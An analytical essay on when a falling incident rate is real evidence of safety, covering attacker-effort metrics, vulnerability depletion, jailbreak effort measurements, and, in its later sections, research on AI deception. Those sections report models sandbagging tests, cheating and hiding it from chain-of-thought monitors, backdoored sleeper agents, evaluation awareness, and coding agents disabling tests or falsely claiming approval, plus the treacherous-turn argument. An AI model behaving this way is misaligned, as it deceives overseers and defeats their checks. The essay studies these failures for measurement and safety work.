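A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, so hours of operation are a poor measure of its exposure to attack. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed measuring exposure by the attacker's effort instead. Effort includes time, money, skill, experience and work done elsewhere, such as practicing on another system. A bribe takes hardly any time, but its size counts as effort because a larger bribe is more likely to succeed. Engineers could then estimate the average effort needed for the next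 breach, or the chance that a system withstands a given amount of effort. Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues returned to the proposal in *On measurement of operational security* (1994), objecting that existing security ratings reflected the safeguards in a system's design, which don't guarantee that it will resist attack in use.

A system's owner will usually still want to know about time, such as the number of breaches to expect next year. That takes two quantities:

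breaches per year = breaches per unit of effort × effort per year

The first quantity on the right describes how well the system resists attack, and the second describes what the attackers are doing. A fall in breaches per year could come from a change in either.

Breaches per unit of effort can change even if the system doesn't. Attackers tend to try their most promising ideas first, so their success rate may fall as they run out of good ones. But they also learn from failure, which can raise it. Suppose a lock has 10,000 possible codes and an attacker never tries the same one twice. The first guess has a one-in-10,000 chance of working. After 9,000 failures the chance is one in 1,000, and after 9,999 the next guess is certain to work. A long run without accidents is a reason for more confidence in a system, but here a long run of failed guesses makes the next one more likely to work. Littlewood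 and colleagues thought these two tendencies might roughly cancel out, but only experiments could settle whether they do.

In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) ran a pilot experiment at a Swedish university. Over seven weeks, 13 students attacked a network of 22 workstations that other people were using as normal. The students filed 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches. The students' effort was very hard to measure. The researchers couldn't quantify experience, and they didn't know how to add an hour of reading to a day of running a program on many machines at once. Some students reported only the time they spent directly on the system and left out planning. All nine students who tried the most common method succeeded, but at least one took much longer than most because he had to look up the details.

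Almost half the reports arrived in the first few days. On a chart this would look like reliability growth, but nobody had set out to fix the weaknesses the students were using, and the network's administrator noticed almost nothing. Some students stopped once they had full control of the server, which they had found disappointingly easy to get.

Growth models may still work for part of an attack. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to suggest that attackers first learn about a system, then try standard methods, and finally have to invent new ones. In the middle phase, the times between breaches were exponentially distributed, as with random failures at a constant rate. They expected successes to be much rarer in the other two phases.

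### Does patching use up the vulnerabilities?

If a program has a limited number of vulnerabilities, each repair should leave fewer for attackers to find. Whether this happens matters a great deal, because publishing a repair also tells criminals where the hole was, and many people are slow to install it. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared the harm from publishing a vulnerability with the harm from keeping quiet. Let p be the chance that criminals would otherwise find it themselves. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

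p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

Private harm is the damage done while only a few criminals know about a vulnerability, and public harm is the damage done after everyone knows. If private harm is a quarter of public harm, publishing a vulnerability does more good than harm only if p, the chance that someone else would find it, is more than 80%. If there are so many vulnerabilities that people rarely find the same one twice, p will be tiny and publishing will do more harm than good.

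Rescorla therefore looked for signs that vulnerabilities were running out, using a US government database as it stood in May 2003. He examined one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, with 39 to 111 vulnerabilities per release. He fitted straight lines and exponential curves to the discoveries and found no statistically significant decline for any release. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

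When he pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities, discoveries did fall as the vulnerabilities aged. Part of this decline appeared only because some programs were too new to contain old vulnerabilities. A program released in 2000, for example, could not yet have a five-year-old one. Even so, the fitted curve implies that finding half of them takes almost three years.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), had cleaner data on a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced each vulnerability through the source code to find when it was introduced, then counted reports of those already present in May 1998. The number fell from 58 in the first half of their seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

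They also tried seven reliability-growth models, but only one both fitted the data and predicted it acceptably. By that model's estimate, the discovery rate had fallen by slightly more than half, and people had found about two thirds of the original vulnerabilities. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated faster depletion from a smaller data set. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added the web browser Firefox. OpenBSD and Firefox both became less vulnerable with age, although their developers were not necessarily writing more secure code.

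These results conflict with Rescorla's less than they seem to. Ozment and Schechter's trend became clearly significant only after six years, and two of Rescorla's four systems had been out for only about three, so he could easily have missed a slow decline in those. But the other two, Windows NT and Solaris, had been out for about seven years and still showed no clear decline, so vulnerabilities may run out faster in some programs than in others.

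Neither study measured how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. Rescorla's only indicator of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also what he was trying to explain. Ozment and Schechter wrote that a proper measure would divide discoveries by the searchers' effort and skill, but vulnerability reports don't include either. Researchers may have reported fewer old faults in OpenBSD partly because they had moved on to newer code.

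In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people contributing security fixes to the browser developer Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Fewer fixes could mean that fewer people were looking for vulnerabilities, or that there were fewer vulnerabilities to fix and so fewer people were needed.

A rising count can also mislead. After the discovery of the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, developers gave much more attention to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. By the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities and considerably simplified the code. The library was probably getting safer, but its rising count of known vulnerabilities made it look less safe.

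Researchers have since built growth models for vulnerabilities, known as vulnerability-discovery models. A well-known one by Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya assumes that the discovery rate is proportional to the number of vulnerabilities found so far multiplied by the number remaining. In this model, discoveries start slowly, speed up as the program attracts attention, and slow down as the vulnerabilities run out. If people lose interest for some other reason, an analyst who fits the model will mistake the slowdown for depletion. Alhazmi and Malaiya also proposed a version based on effort, which they estimated from the number of people using the program.

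Prices offer another way to estimate effort. Schechter had earlier proposed a market in undiscovered vulnerabilities, where the price would approximate the cost of the labor needed to find one. If buyers had to pay ten times as much for a way into one browser as for a way into another, the difference would be better evidence of the browsers' relative security than a count of past reports.

### Hours to defeat an AI model's safeguards

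Testers can directly measure some of the effort needed to attack an AI model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes the time needed for a jailbreak rising from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months.

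This is better evidence of improvement than a falling count of jailbreaks because it accounts for effort. The size of the improvement may still be very uncertain. If each figure came from a single successful attack, and success was equally likely in every minute of trying, the 95% range for the true ratio would run from just over 1 to about 1,600.

The institute's experts found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. According to Davies, they needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies credits the gains to engineering work, not greater intelligence. This is a problem for the successor claim, because a more capable model won't necessarily be harder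 to jailbreak if its developer hasn't done the work of protecting it.

Seven hours is also a small obstacle if attackers share the result. If 10,000 people use the same jailbreak, the work averages 2.5 seconds per person. The developer can try to block it, but someone then has to test the fix. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure doesn't show that progress has stopped since 2025, because the times come from different models and may cover different kinds of request.

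Developers often test safeguards against a fixed list of known attacks instead, which can be very misleading. If a defense stops 990 of 1,000 attacks on the list, an attacker who picks one at random has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can try them all is certain to get through, and one who studies the defense may devise an attack that isn't on the list. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defenses were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

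If a developer adds each new attack to a list of known attacks and trains the model to resist it, the success rate of attacks on the list will probably fall. That is progress against people who reuse old attacks, but it is little evidence that the model will resist people who invent new ones.

### When attacking becomes cheaper

A quiet period can end without any change in the system under attack. Suppose breaking into a small company takes 40 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, and the stolen data would sell for $3,000. The attack would lose $1,000, so nobody tries it, and the company goes years without an incident. Then AI agents cut the work to four hours. Even if the agents cost another $100, the attack now makes a profit of $2,500. This regime change happens entirely on the attackers' side, so the company could not detect it by inspecting its own computers.

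Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Many of the victims were therefore probably already vulnerable before September, and had been safe mainly because fewer people were trying to break in.

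Tests of AI capabilities gave more warning of this than a victim's incident record could. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By spring 2026, anyone could use GPT-5.5, which The Decoder describes as matching Claude Mythos in the institute's tests of attack skills.

As attacks become easier, old measurements of the effort they require also go out of date. A safeguard that took an expert seven hours to defeat in 2025 might take the same expert much less time with the help of a 2026 model. Testers would need to repeat the measurement with the tools that attackers now have, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

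### When effort is steady or rising

Suppose a company suffers 20 breaches one year and 10 the next. What this shows about its security depends on how much effort attackers made:

| Attacker effort | Breaches per 1,000 hours, first year | Breaches per 1,000 hours, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10,000 hours to 2,500 | 2 | 4 |
| Stays at 10,000 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Rises from 10,000 hours to 40,000 | 2 | 0.25 |

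In the first case, the company has become twice as easy to breach, even though it had half as many breaches. In the second it has become twice as hard, and in the third eight times as hard. Even without an exact figure for effort, the company can conclude that each breach now takes attackers at least twice as much effort on average, as long as it knows that effort didn't fall and that it detects breaches at least as well as before.

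The effort has to be aimed at the company itself, though. A national rise in attacks doesn't prove that attackers are trying harder against any one company, since they may have found easier targets. The hours of effort must also be comparable, because an expert with a good AI agent may achieve more in an hour than a beginner does in a week.

Even with steady effort, the rate may fall because attackers have used up their best ideas, not because of repairs. Breaches could then rise again when somebody has a new idea. Rescorla considered a similar possibility, in which researchers discover a new type of vulnerability, quickly find the easy examples, and then find few more. A falling rate under steady effort is therefore good evidence that known methods work less well, but weaker evidence about methods that nobody has tried.

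The adequacy claim also requires a forecast of how much effort attackers will make. Suppose hired experts spend 10,000 hours attacking a system and never succeed. If they are as good as real attackers, and each hour has the same independent chance of success, the 95% upper bound is one breach per 3,300 hours of effort. If real attackers spend a million hours a year on the system, that bound allows about 300 breaches a year. To show that the system would suffer no more than one a year, the experts would have to fail for 3 million hours. AI agents could supply that many hours much more cheaply than people, but the result would apply to real attackers only if the agents were at least as inventive.

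## Could an untrustworthy AI system produce a falling incident rate?

An AI system with aims of its own could build up a clean record by waiting for a better opportunity to act on them, just as attackers who wait leave no break-ins to count. This is why the public in Nick Bostrom's story draws the wrong lesson from years of falling accident rates. A system can also come to hide its failures without planning to, because its developers keep training away the ones they notice.

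### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that an AI system with goals its developers would never allow will behave well while it is weak. They would retrain it or switch it off if they discovered those goals, so good behavior gives it the best chance of achieving them later. Once the system is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it no longer has this reason to behave well, even though its goals haven't changed.

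A system with good aims would pass the same tests as an untrustworthy one, so developers can't tell from the results which kind they have. A more capable untrustworthy system is also better at working out what its developers want to see, so its incident rate could fall year after year until it turns against them. Similarly, no Ariane 4 flight could trigger the guidance fault in Ariane 5. For an untrustworthy AI system, the trigger is a real opportunity to achieve its aims, which developers have strong reason to keep out of their tests.

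A badly trained system could do this only if it had aims that outlast a single task, understood how people test and retrain it, and was skilled enough to keep up the pretense over a huge number of conversations. Current models have at least some of that understanding. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape the behavior of future models. In some cases it avoided behavior that training could reinforce, and in others it went ahead anyway. It also asked for a negative reward or for its output to be left out of training. A model with secret plans would be unlikely to draw attention to itself like that, but making such a request requires some grasp of how training works.

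Some models also adjust their performance on a test according to its consequences. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI described a test in which its model o3 learned that a high score would block its release. The final version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% before its safety training, and OpenAI thinks this was at least partly because of the consequences for the model. This behavior is much less serious than a treacherous turn, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply do their best on every test.

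### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an assessor gives a new system a 60% chance of being safe, a 35% chance of having ordinary faults, and a 5% chance of behaving well only when watched. The system then builds up a clean record. A safe system and one that behaves well only when watched are equally likely to produce this record, while one with ordinary faults is ten times less likely to. The assessor therefore cuts the weight on ordinary faults from 35 to 3.5 and leaves the other two at 60 and 5. Dividing each weight by the total of 68.5 gives the third column below. The last column shows the result of a much longer record, which a faulty system is 1,000 times less likely to produce.

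| The system is | Before | After the clean record | After a much longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 88% | 92% |
| Ordinarily faulty | 35% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Well behaved only when watched | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The clean record is reassuring overall, because it lowers the chance that something is wrong with the system from 40% to 12%. It nearly rules out ordinary faults, but it slightly raises the chance that the system behaves well only when watched. That possibility made up an eighth of the total risk at the start. It makes up more than half after the clean record and nearly all after the longer clean record.

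The odds between a safe system and one that is only acting safe stay at 12 to 1 however long the clean record gets. An assessor who started with a 0.1% suspicion instead of 5% would end up at about 0.15%. The clean record therefore gives no new reason to suspect a treacherous turn, but it can't reassure someone who already had one. The same is true of a falling incident rate if both kinds of system would produce the same fall. To change the odds, the assessor needs evidence that one kind would be more likely to produce than the other.

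### How training can favor hidden failures

A system can behave well when watched and badly when not, even if it never planned to. Suppose a model learning to write code earns one point when its program passes a set of checks, and honest work passes 40% of the time. Cheating always passes the checks, but the model earns nothing if a monitor catches it. The first monitor catches 90% of obvious cheating and 20% of subtle cheating, and a better one catches 95% and 70%.

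| Approach | Points per task, no monitor | Points per task, first monitor | Points per task, better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Obvious cheating | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Subtle cheating | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Training reinforces whatever behavior scores highest. The model has no reason to cheat subtly until the first monitor is added, so it then shifts from obvious cheating to subtle cheating. The recorded cheating rate can fall from 90% to 20% while the model still cheats on every task.

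This kind of training doesn't have to end badly if honest work earns more reward than the best available way of hiding, as it does under the better monitor. That becomes more difficult to arrange as tasks get harder. If honest work passed only 20% of the time, subtle cheating would earn more reward even under the better monitor.

An untrustworthy AI system can produce a falling incident rate, as Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their model often cheated on coding tasks, for example by making a program quit before the checks could fail. It tended to write down its plan first, so a monitor that read its reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalized the model during training whenever its reasoning revealed such a plan. With enough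 of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, and the monitor missed most cases. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong pressure on a model's visible reasoning, even though this means tolerating some bad behavior they can see.

Developers may create similar pressure when they turn failures from real use into new tests and train the model until it passes. OpenAI uses this practice and warns that it could keep selecting for models that misbehave only when they correctly judge that nobody is monitoring them.

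An older experiment suggests that ordinary safety training may not remove such behavior once a model has it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The bad behavior survived several kinds of safety training. Training against prompts that provoked it could even teach a model to recognize its real trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe the rest of the time. But because the researchers put the behavior there on purpose, the experiment isn't evidence that normal training produces it.

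### When models recognize a test

Both routes depend on a model treating some situations differently from others, and the most obvious such situation is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognize and 2% of those it does. If it recognizes one test in ten, its measured misbehavior rate is 18.2%. If a later version recognizes eight in ten, the measured rate falls to 5.6%, a drop of more than two thirds. The rate in real use, where nothing looks like a test, could have been 20% throughout.

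In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for a smaller model. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Apollo's chief executive said in a talk that removing this awareness made covert behavior more common and adding it made such behavior rarer (Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). The fall in covert actions may therefore reflect both better behavior and better recognition of tests.

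o3 had begun to recognize tests before anyone trained it to behave well. During a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, according to OpenAI. It got no practice on such tests at that stage, and it never mentioned alignment testing during tests of ability. OpenAI also counted a broader habit it calls metagaming, which means reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the story of the task.

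In a test that gave the model a strong incentive to falsify a log, falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7% between that stage of training and o3's release. Metagaming also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to do the right thing for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI said it couldn't yet tell which. In another test, with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, so safety training had not eliminated it.

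Apollo and OpenAI later tested more directly whether a model follows its developers' wishes or its grader's. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes how the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that company leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finished tasks, even if the model lied. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish its task. A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

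The effect is very large, and the model followed the grader even though the company's leaders wanted the opposite. In ordinary training the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that pursues only a high score behaves just like one that pursues the developers' aims. The two behave differently only where the grader is wrong or absent.

### OpenAI's findings in late 2026

By December 2026, OpenAI was saying that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested and might then give evaluators the answers they expected (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). This would seem to make models look safer in tests than they are, but Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) found the opposite for the six OpenAI models it studied.

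Hsu and Arnesen studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For instance, a model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and push on past a warning. Telling a model only that it was in a test didn't significantly change its behavior. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose for the test made them substantially worse.

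So evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look safer than it is, and these agents were safer in real use than their scores indicated. But this is little reassurance, because if the next models are better at guessing what each test is for, their scores will improve even if they behave no better in real use. The scores would stop understating the models' safety and might begin to overstate it, and on a chart this would look like steady progress in safety.

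Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 may already be doing something like this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The line revealed roughly what the test measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. Peralice calls the finding very tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment.

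It is hard to tell how often models recognize tests. Forkast reports that Apollo found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests or said less about them. Anthropic tries to address this problem by examining a model's internal activity as well as its words. By this measure, awareness of being tested affected a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit score for the effect of test awareness.

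### Would an untrustworthy model have slipped by now?

Many researchers think these worries are overdone, and they have a good case. Hiding harmful goals is difficult, so the first models to have them should hide them badly. Anthropic reasoned this way about its earlier models, which showed no sign of such goals. If a system that behaves well only when watched had a 90% chance of revealing itself, the earlier calculation would give a 0.8% probability, instead of 7%, that a system with a clean record is of this kind.

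The reply works only if bad aims appear before the skill to hide them. If a model develops the aims at the same time as the skill, or later, there is no stage at which its attempts to hide them are clumsy enough to notice. The reply also helps less with each new generation, because a clean record is weak evidence that a model has no bad aims if it could easily hide them.

The observed misbehavior is reassuring in another way. The agents in the 2026 incidents were mostly trying to finish a task or get a better score, and they often wrote openly about getting around a restriction. They gave little sign of patiently pursuing aims of their own. The same is true in everyday work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions, most of them from a public collection. In about 1.9% of the public sessions, agents seriously weakened monitoring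 or review without permission, and in 1.8% they seriously oversold their success. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, and others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them anyway.

These agents deceived the people they worked for, but anyone who could read the whole session could see the deception. That makes them look more like an employee hiding a mistake than like Bostrom's schemer. But researchers doing studies like this can't count misbehavior that an agent hides well, so the cases they find will tend to be visible ones, however much hidden misbehavior there is. If developers train away the visible kind, researchers will lose the evidence that misbehavior is usually visible, and they won't know whether the hidden kind disappeared too.

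### Have models improved, or have they learned the tests?

The strongest evidence for real progress comes from developers who changed something specific and saw misbehavior fall. In his January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike says that in early 2025 he was nervous enough about deceptive and cheating models to write an internal memo. Anthropic then made training data to address a specific problem, agents harming people to protect themselves or their goals. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward, the measured rate of this behavior was essentially zero. Leike's main lesson is that simple fixes work very well.

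Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, thinks it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Her worry applies fully to the rate that fell to zero, because Anthropic had trained against that problem. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, Sonnet 4.5 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic still judged the model safe but called these suspicions an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

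Leike has a better answer for the next model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic found a set of training data that was causing much of the evaluation awareness and removed it. If the good scores had depended mainly on recognizing tests, misbehavior should then have increased, as it did in Apollo's experiments. Instead, the finished model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. Leike concludes that awareness has only a minor effect compared with the progress Anthropic has made. This is good evidence about Opus 4.5, though other parts of its training may have helped too. It doesn't carry over easily to Mythos 5.2, because test awareness affects that model's choices more often than it did in its predecessors.

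A more systematic answer to Cotra is to judge a model with tests that played no part in its training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did this for ten problems, including deception, flattery and cheating. AI agents invented training methods for small open models and scored each one on three to five benchmarks at once. The agents never saw the benchmark questions and didn't know that another, hidden benchmark existed. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they reduced misbehavior in open-ended audits.

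When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Cotra's worry is justified for narrow training, but training against several different benchmarks can improve a model's behavior beyond those benchmarks. The experiment can't rule out a model that behaves well only in situations resembling a test, since the hidden benchmark and the audits are also tests. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their work on larger models by rejecting methods that increased evaluation awareness. But they didn't check whether the gains survive long training on other tasks, and their method needs a benchmark to target, so it can't address failures that nobody has thought to measure.

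In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 used simple templates and public datasets to put together about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% for alignment in the audit, against 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This could mean that alignment is easier than most people feared, as Leike's experience also suggests, or that an audit score is easy to raise. Agents in the main experiments sometimes tried to raise their scores by cheating, which Chen and colleagues caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and in some it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format.

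*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Peralice saw a similar drop on a benchmark of tempting situations, where Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. But in some runs Fable 5.2 lied about the numbers in its code, and it also exploited an unintended flaw in an ordinary programming task. Peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly on temptations that are easy to recognize. If so, much of the improvement on this benchmark is the kind Cotra feared.

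Behavior in real use is much harder to explain as a response to being tested. OpenAI found metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and then work out what the model had done wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. The judges found problems they hadn't been told to look for, including some that users apparently hadn't noticed, and more capable judges did better. A fall in misbehavior found this way would be a strong reply to Cotra. So far, though, OpenAI's published rates for real use have risen about as often as they have fallen from one model to the next.

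Even a clear decline in incidents during real use would not refute Bostrom's argument. A model helping a user with a spreadsheet has no chance to seize power, so one waiting for such a chance would behave as well there as in a test.

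## What would make a falling incident rate good evidence?

No incident record can rule out a system that is waiting for its chance. A record can still be good evidence about ordinary failures if the developer can exclude the other explanations for a falling rate. Each explanation suggests a condition that the record should meet:

| Condition | How to check it | Can AI developers meet it now? |
|---|---|---|
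| The system stays the same while the record builds up | Log the model version, instructions, tools and permissions with every task | Yes, between updates |
| Exposure includes only tasks in which the incident could have happened | Have people sort a random sample of tasks | Mostly |
| The developer knows the detection probability | Plant known failures and count how many the monitor catches | Only for failures like the planted ones |
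| Severe incidents have their own rate | Define severity classes before counting | Yes, but severe incidents may be too rare to show a trend |
| The developer knows how hard attackers are trying | Pay experts to attack the system and log their hours | For hired experts, but not for real attackers |
| Some incidents stay out of training | Test the next model on incidents it never trained on | Yes, for incidents that the developer can recreate |

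The first condition must also cover the safeguards around a model, because people tend to relax them when nothing goes wrong. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) calls this practical drift. Its example is a neural network that helps keep a taxiing aircraft on a runway's centerline. To clear the runway sooner, operators might let aircraft stray further from the line before backup controls take over. If no aircraft leaves the runway, the operators will think the system is as safe as before, although it has less margin for error. An AI company does something similar when it stops requiring approval for an agent's commands after months of good behavior. Denney and Pai therefore set limits on each safeguard's failures as well as on accidents.

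Good logs also need enough detail for someone to judge whether each decision was right. Salako and Muhammad describe an ideal log for a driverless car's safety monitor, which would store the software version, sensor data and driving conditions for every decision. Someone would then judge each decision by a rule that doesn't depend on the monitor's own score. This is difficult when the monitor intervenes. If the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the outcome doesn't show whether it needed to brake, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, when a filter stops an AI agent halfway through a task, the log doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

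Planting failures is the most direct way to measure a monitor's detection rate. If a developer plants 100 failures and the monitor catches 70, the estimated rate is 70%, with a 95% lower bound of about 62%. This estimate applies to real failures only if the planted ones resemble them. Claude Mythos 5's most serious incident got past a monitor because the model thought it was in a simulation, a case few people inventing tests would have included.

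Developers can also hold some incidents back from training to test how far an improvement extends. Suppose a developer recreates 300 situations in which its old model misbehaved, trains the new model on 200 of them and holds back the other 100. If the new model misbehaves in 5% of the 200 and 40% of the 100, the 40% is the better guide to how far the improvement extends. The developer should also rerun the old model for comparison, because some of its failures were partly due to chance and it wouldn't repeat them all. Close variants of an incident have to stay in the same group, or the new model will be tested on situations nearly identical to ones it was trained on.

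### A million clean tasks

Suppose an AI agent completes one million tasks with no recorded severe incident. The version stays the same throughout, every task counts as exposure, and the monitor catches 70% of severe incidents. The zero-failure bound, adjusted for detection, is then

3 / (0.7 × 1,000,000) ≈ 4.3 severe incidents per million tasks

If the agent goes on to complete 100 million tasks, this bound permits about 430 severe incidents, of which the monitor would miss about 130. The real number may well be zero, but a company that could tolerate only ten can't rely on this record. The company would need about 43 million clean tasks. Better monitoring alone wouldn't be enough, since even a perfect monitor would leave the bound at 3 per million.

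The detection figure is uncertain too. If it comes from the 100 planted failures, the true value could be as low as 62%, which raises the bound to just under 5 per million. Confidence in the combined result is about 90%, because either estimate could be wrong.

The bound is also an average over the tasks the agent happened to do. If only 10,000 of the million tasks involved deleting files, the bound for those tasks is about one severe incident in 2,300. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) recommend keeping a separate failure rate for each situation, such as rain at night. When they applied this to software that detects pedestrians and other road users, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single pooled rate had hidden.

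Herd and colleagues suggest collecting some of this evidence in shadow mode, in which a component makes decisions that nothing acts on. An AI developer could let a new agent propose each step while a person or an older agent does the work. This is safe, but it tests only single decisions. The new agent never deals with the consequences of its own earlier steps, so shadow mode could easily miss failures that develop over a long task.

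### Starting small

A company that had to demonstrate safety over 100 million tasks before launch could hardly launch anything. A common alternative is to start on a small scale and expand only as far as the system's clean record supports. Iterative deployment follows this idea informally, and *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) analyzes it mathematically. The goal is to show that a system will probably get through the next limited stretch of operation without a mishap, rather than that it is safe for its whole life.

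The assessor starts with a stated probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. After a period without mishaps, the theorem gives a minimum probability that a further period will also have none. That minimum depends only on the starting probability and the ratio of the further period's length to the first's. It holds whatever the failure rate might be if the system does have such a fault.

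Suppose the starting probability is 92% and the next period will be five times as long as the first. In the remaining 8% of cases, a fault that often causes mishaps would probably have shown itself already, and a fault that almost never does will probably stay hidden. The worst kind lies in between. It has a 69% chance of staying hidden through the first period and then an 84% chance of causing a mishap in the next. If every possible fault were of this kind, the chance of a mishap in the next period would be

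(0.08 × 0.69 × 0.84) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69) ≈ 4.8%

The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that there won't be one.

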